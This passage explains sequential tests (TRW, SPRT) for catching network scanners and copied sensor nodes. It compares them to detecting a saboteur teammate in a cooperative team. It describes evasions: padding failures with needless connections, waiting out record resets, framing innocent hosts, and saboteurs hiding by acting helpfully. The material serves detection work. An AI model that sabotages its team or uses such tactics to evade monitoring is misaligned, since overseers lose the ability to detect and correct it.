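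Weaver and colleagues tested this detector on a 72-minute recording of traffic at LBL. With a threshold of five, it flagged more than 470 outside computers. They checked the 19 with counts below 20, where they most expected mistakes, and found that one had been flagged wrongly. The detector also flagged six of LBL's own computers, all harmless, including one that seemed to be monitoring printers. It would still have flagged three of the six at a threshold of ten, which Weaver and colleagues suggest as a starting point for containing worms inside an organisation.

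Sequential tests can also react too slowly to fast scanners. The version of TRW in Bro 1.4 waits five minutes before it counts an unanswered attempt as a failure, so a scanner sending 100 probes a second could send 30,000 before the first one counted. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) therefore combines sequential testing with a limit on how quickly a computer can open new connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies a sequential test to the connection rate itself.

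An attacker can also frame an innocent computer by forging its address as the sender of probes. LBL guarded against this with a list of important computers that its system would never block. A saboteur in a team could similarly frame an honest teammate by blocking a door so that the teammate's attempts to help keep failing.

### What network operators use

TRW was part of working security software. Alsaleh and van Oorschot describe a version in Bro that could block the scanners it found. Slides on the website of Zeek, as Bro is now called, list a TRW detector and include log entries from 2016. According to its manual, CERT NetSA's scan-detection tool *rwscan* uses TRW as its primary method, with default probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. When TRW is inconclusive, it uses a slower statistical model.

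*How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It* (Sharma, 2026) describes Simple Scan, a simpler detector that Zeek users can also choose. This package flags an outside computer after 25 failed connections to different combinations of address and port. It ignores successful connections, so an attacker can't offset failures by visiting known servers. But like the three-flag rule for the trivia assistant, it eventually flags an honest computer that stays busy long enough. A computer whose connections fail 20% of the time would reach 25 failures after about 125 attempts.

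Simple Scan limits this problem by discarding its record of a computer after 15 minutes without a failure, although a patient scanner can exploit this. It also lowers the threshold to ten for a computer that has contacted three unused addresses, which nobody has a legitimate reason to visit. The threshold is 250 for computers inside the network, which produce more harmless failures.

### Copied nodes in sensor networks

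Testing for compromised sensors in a network is closer to the problem of detecting a hostile teammate. An attacker can capture a sensor, extract its secret keys and load them onto copies, which the network then accepts as genuine. *Fast Detection of Mobile Replica Node Attacks in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Ho, Wright and Das, 2011) describes how to detect such copies among sensors that move.

One method applies a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to the speed implied by a sensor's successive reports of its time and position. A genuine sensor can't exceed a known top speed, but when two copies in different places report under the same identity, that identity appears to move faster than that. Measurement errors occasionally make a genuine sensor look too fast too, so one such report isn't proof that the sensor has been copied.

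Suppose these errors make a genuine sensor look impossibly fast in 10% of its reports, while a copied identity looks impossibly fast in 90%. Each impossible speed then adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence that the identity was copied. Three in a row give 6.6 nats, enough for an accusation at error rates of 1% and 5%.

Ho and colleagues evaluated the method with mathematical analysis and simulations, not in a deployed sensor network. Mishra and colleagues (2017) note that few methods exist for mobile networks and that most depend on a central base station. *Improved fault tolerant SPRT detection method for node replication attacks* (2022) says that some SPRT-based methods need much less computing and communication than most alternatives.

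The test detects copying but does not reveal a sensor's objective. A captured sensor with no copies could send false readings and still pass, since it never seems to be in two places at once. Copies that stay close together might also pass.

### From remote computers to teammates

None of these systems tests whether a teammate is pursuing the team's reward. TRW detects hosts that don't know the network, because their connection attempts often fail. A search engine scanning for web servers fails in the same way as an attacker, and Jung and colleagues let each site decide whether such scanning is acceptable. A hostile insider who already knows the network would rarely make failed connection attempts. Similarly, a saboteur in a team usually knows the environment as well as its teammates do, so it doesn't have to make mistakes that reveal it.

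Connection failures are also unusually convenient evidence because a detector can observe them easily and a scanner produces them with almost every probe. For benign computers, TRW requires only the probability that a connection attempt succeeds, which a site can estimate from thousands of them a day. An observer of a teammate needs a probability for every action in every state, often estimated from a few games, and many of those actions are goal-ambiguous. Even with only one probability to estimate, TRW performed badly on a network where benign computers' connection attempts failed more often than assumed.

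A saboteur who hides by loading boxes still helps the team, which gives teams one advantage over networks. A scanner can hide its failures by opening web pages it doesn't need, which takes almost no effort and doesn't help the network.

Network designers can also make attackers easier to detect. Weaver and colleagues suggest spreading an organisation's computers over a larger range of private addresses. If 65,536 workstations are spread over about 16.8 million addresses, a random probe has a 1 in 256 chance of finding one. A team's designer can similarly add more situations where cooperative and adversarial teammates would act differently, such as the light boxes along the corridor. But the saboteur can choose to load those boxes, while a scanner that doesn't know which addresses are empty can't avoid them.
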